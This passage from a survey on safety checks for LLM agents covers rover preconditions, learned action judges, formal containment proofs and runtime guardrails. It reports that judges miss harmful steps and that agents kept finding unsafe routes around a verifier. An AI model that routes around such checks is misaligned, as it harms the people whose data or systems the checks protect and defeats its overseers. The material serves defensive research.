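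- An irreversible action may run only if all its preconditions are known to be true.

These preconditions include safety requirements. For example, the rover can physically set cargo down on an occupied stand, but the handover has the precondition that the stand is free.

If it is not yet known whether a precondition of an irreversible action holds, the executor calculates the set of measurements that would determine this in time and use the fewest resources. If no set of measurements can determine it in time, the executor stops the mission.

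Huang and colleagues prove that no irreversible action ever starts on a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. The proof assumes that

- the executor's trusted starting facts are true,
- actions change only the facts listed as their effects,
- nothing else changes between the last telemetry reading and the action,
- any measurement that gives a definite answer gives the right one.

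The executor's definite marks are then correct at the start, and each update keeps them correct. A measurement records the true value, and if the sensors cannot confirm an action's effect, the executor marks that effect undecided. Just before each action, telemetry refreshes the marks for anything that may change by itself. An irreversible action starts only when the executor has marked all its preconditions true, so those preconditions hold. The executor therefore follows Moses's principle for irreversible actions, and the proof does not depend on the planner's beliefs.

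Reversible actions get the looser rule because a wrong guess only wastes time. A rover that reaches for a spare in an empty slot loses a few seconds and learns that the slot is empty. If the strict rule required knowledge for every action, a rover that knows neither what it is holding nor which supports are free may have no permitted plan. It needs an empty gripper to read a label, and it could only empty the gripper onto a support that it knows is free.

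Huang and colleagues compared their method, AKR, with the rules of two earlier planners. They ran 21,000 quick trials per rule in a sampled world with correct measurements, and 27 runs per rule in a detailed simulation of the rover.

| Rule | Needed for a reversible action | Needed for an irreversible action | Quick trials with a hazardous action | Rover runs completed | Median time relative to the fastest run |
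|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKR | Nothing known false | Everything known true | 0 | 25 of 27 | 1.10 |
| K-replanner | Everything known true | Everything known true | 0 | 25 of 27 | 1.50 |
| FF-Replan | Nothing known false | Nothing known false | About 7% | 24 of 27 | 1.13 |

In all 58 rover runs with AKR, including special tests, the language model proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times on its own, and the executor withheld all 19. Under the FF-Replan rule, 21 such actions went ahead and 8 were hazardous. In about 70% of the quick trials in which FF-Replan took a hazardous action, the false precondition had never been checked. AKR made 19 sets of measurements to check preconditions before irreversible actions, and 17 of them took only 5.7 seconds each.

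Prewritten procedures like those spacecraft use completed none of the seven missions with unforeseen faults, while AKR completed 20 of 21 runs of those missions. The procedures were much faster at routine deliveries, taking about 470 seconds compared with 1,201 for AKR. These times exclude the model's thinking time, a median of 744 seconds per AKR run.

The weakest assumption is that definite measurements are always right. In the rover runs, 0.72% of sensor values were wrong. The quick trials produced no hazardous actions at error rates up to 2%, but 2 in 1,000 at 5%. Errors in those trials were independent, so a shadow that caused errors in several cameras at once could lead to more hazardous actions.

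The division into reversible and irreversible actions also depends on actions going as intended. Picking up and placing an item counted as reversible, but the rover dropped items 10 times in 196 attempts and could not lift anything off the ground. Five AKR runs failed for this reason.

### A learned judge of preconditions

Nobody has a list of relevant facts for most computer desktops. Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, turn recurring office tasks into reusable programs, and have a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, judge whether each step should run. Before every action that changes something, the judge receives the task, the code of the step, an explanation of it, the current screen and a list of the steps already done. It answers yes or no. The software does not simply take the answer, but compares the probabilities that the model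 gives to each:

p_no = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The judge blocks the action if p_no reaches a threshold θ. If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, then p_no is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and the action runs because this is below the study's threshold of 0.78. To choose θ, a developer first runs the judge on finished programs without letting it block anything. The developer then picks the lowest threshold that keeps the share of successful runs in which the judge would have wrongly blocked an action within a chosen limit.

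Suh and colleagues tested the programs against an agent that plans from scratch each time and two other methods of reusing experience. On 361 desktop tasks with Claude Opus 5 as the underlying model, the programs solved 72.0% of the tasks in all three attempts. The agent solved 68.4%, and the other methods solved 67.6% and 45.2%. A run of the agent cost 217 times as much as a run of the program.

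The judge had no such baseline, and Suh and colleagues only compared two models in the role. They started correct programs from altered states, for example with a dialog box in the way, and identified 24 steps that the judge should have blocked. One model missed 17 of them and wrongly interrupted at most 8.4% of correct runs in any setting. The other missed only 6, but wrongly interrupted between 9.4% and 25.0% of correct runs, depending on the setting. With only 24 cases, the second model's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 45%. Even 12% is far too high for a judge to be the only protection against deleting a database.

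Suh and colleagues set the threshold where they did because they consider wrongly blocking an action worse than wrongly allowing one, provided that separate guardrails cover irreversible actions. If the judge's reply contains neither yes nor no, the action goes ahead.

Unlike Huang and colleagues, they also check reversible actions. On a web page, a consent banner can intercept a click, and every later step then runs on a page in the wrong state. The rover's reversible actions are assumed to stop without effect when a precondition is false, but this is not guaranteed on a desktop.

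### Rules, judges and the facts they use

A logical check always gives the same answer for the same facts, which makes it possible to prove something about every action an agent could propose. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this for PocketFlow, a small framework that connects language models to tools. The proof assumes that the model may return any action of the permitted type, including harmful ones, and shows that the framework never produces an external effect that breaks the stated policy. The same method could prove that no deletion is sent to the database unless the record "backup verified" is true.

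Such a proof assumes that every external effect passes through the framework, and it can't show that the policy is wise or that the record is correct. If the permitted type includes "run this shell command" with any text allowed, the policy has to determine what the text will do.

A learned judge's error rate is measured on a sample and may not hold for other software. But the judge can detect problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an unexpected dialog box.

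The contrast is less sharp when we consider where the facts come from. Althoubi's syntax check uses the shell's own parser, so it is exact for complete commands. The lunar executor reasons by logic, but some of its facts come from a vision-language model that answers questions about camera images. Its sources also differ in accuracy, with label readings wrong 0.57% of the time and readings of whether the gripper held something wrong 4.69% of the time. The desktop judge relies partly on another model's explanations of each step. For example, closing an application looks destructive without the information that the next step edits the application's file on disk.

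An agent's memory is another source of facts, but it goes out of date. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), the baseline agent that always went ahead had a harm rate of 69%. A sensible design uses a learned model to supply the facts that only it can extract, marks them undecided when the model's confidence is low, and leaves decisions about irreversible actions to a rule.

Someone also has to write the rules. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and consider this step the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary English into a planning language had the right meaning. A valid proof based on a mistranslated safety precondition would not show that the action is safe.

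Their survey places three well-known systems by when they check and what they check:

- **AgentSpec** acts while the agent is running. In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, a payment can trigger a test of the amount, and a large amount then requires the user's confirmation.
- **Agent-C**, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), also acts at runtime, but its rules concern the order of events, such as logging in before reading data.
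- **VeriGuard**, from *VeriGuard* (2025), does most of its work beforehand. It generates code that enforces a policy and proves the code correct, and a light monitor applies it later.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, Agent-C achieved perfect conformance on retail and airline tasks, and VeriGuard cut the success rate of attacks to nearly zero. These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Perfect conformance, for instance, means that the agent obeyed every written rule.

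### Conditions that nobody can test in advance

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can establish safety, because the necessary facts become available at different times. Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. Before it sets off, software can compare its plan with the instructions and the home's policies. The robot needs sensor data to detect that one room is closed for a clinical procedure. Whether it avoids a resident who steps into the corridor depends on what happens while it is moving.

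A check "before execution" can happen before the plan starts or before an individual action starts. In the lunar result, Huang and colleagues test each precondition just before the action, when the rover has taken the measurements it needs. The executor therefore establishes every precondition before an irreversible action starts. This result supports the claim that checking the plan is not enough, and it also shows that a check just before an action can prevent an irreversible mistake.

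The remaining failures are dropped items. Whether the gripper will hold depends on forces during the lift, so the system cannot determine this from earlier readings. The proof covers only the conditions at the start of an action, so a danger that arises during the action requires continuous monitoring and something like a fallback controller.

Bensalem and colleagues also claim that a safe agent needs at least three separately certified layers, but this is less convincing as a general rule. They accept that a single component could contain all three stages, though they object that this hides the boundaries between them. Some actions also have no stage that corresponds to movement. If the database is locked, for example, the facts that the software tested stay true until the deletion is complete.

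Other facts may never become available. Suppose an agent orders a payment and the connection drops before a reply arrives. A second attempt is safe only if the first one failed. Suppose also that no observation can reveal whether the first attempt failed, and that the bank neither recognizes nor reverses duplicate payments. Li and colleagues prove that no controller can then guarantee all three of the following: it never wrongly reports success, never pays twice and always pays in the end. The controller has the same information whether or not the first attempt failed, as the original MCAS did with its single sensor, so either choice can be wrong. A bank can solve this by giving each payment a unique number and ignoring repeats, but a better check cannot solve it.

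### Safe steps that add up to an unsafe plan

Suppose one agent deletes old backups to free disk space while another deletes old databases. Deleting a database or its backup is safe as long as the other copy exists. At the start, both deletions are safe, but if both agents run their checks before either acts, they can delete both copies and lose the data. In general, pre_s(a) and pre_s(b) can both hold in a state even though pre_s(b) no longer holds after a. The software has to check each action in the state left by the previous one, and prevent changes between the check and the action.

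Testing a condition again before each action does not help if the condition ignores earlier actions. For example, a rule that caps each transfer at $1,000 permits ten transfers of $900. The designer can fix this by adding the day's running total to the state, which turns a rule about the whole sequence into an ordinary safety precondition. Agent-C's rules about the order of actions can be handled the same way, by recording in the state whether the user has logged in.

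Some steps do no harm but make the rest of the task harder or impossible. In one lunar mission, the inventory mixed up the locations of three items, and the planner had the rover pick up the cargo before its label had been read. Nothing was wrong with the pickup on its own, but the executor then blocked the handover. The rover had to put the item back, read the label and pick it up again, which took about eight minutes, although the reading itself took only 5.7 seconds.

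Blocking unsafe actions may prevent harm without producing a safe plan that works. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) counts tasks that an agent completes within the rules separately from those it completes by breaking them. Dantas and colleagues report that a verifier in that study blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding comes from one study and needs replication. Even a high blocking rate gives less protection when an agent keeps trying. If a verifier has an independent 94% chance of stopping each unsafe attempt, it has only a 54% chance of stopping all of ten attempts.

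One can also look for bad combinations after a run. While building their programs, Suh and colleagues have a model search each trial run for steps that make sense individually but not together, such as saving a file and closing the application before the save finishes. This works because they can reset the computer and try again, but finding a bad combination after a run doesn't help if the agent has already deleted something and the computer can't be reset.

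Checking each step can guarantee that a whole plan is safe if each safety precondition also ensures that the agent can stay safe from the next state onward, as in a controlled invariant set. Moon and Varshney's proof covers action sequences of any length because it shows that each step preserves the required property. For the database, that property would be that a usable copy of every record exists somewhere. Huang and colleagues could write suitable preconditions by hand because their rover has only two irreversible actions. An agent with an unrestricted shell has far more, and no one has a complete list of them. Dantas and colleagues rank enforcing safety over whole plans among the field's most important open problems.
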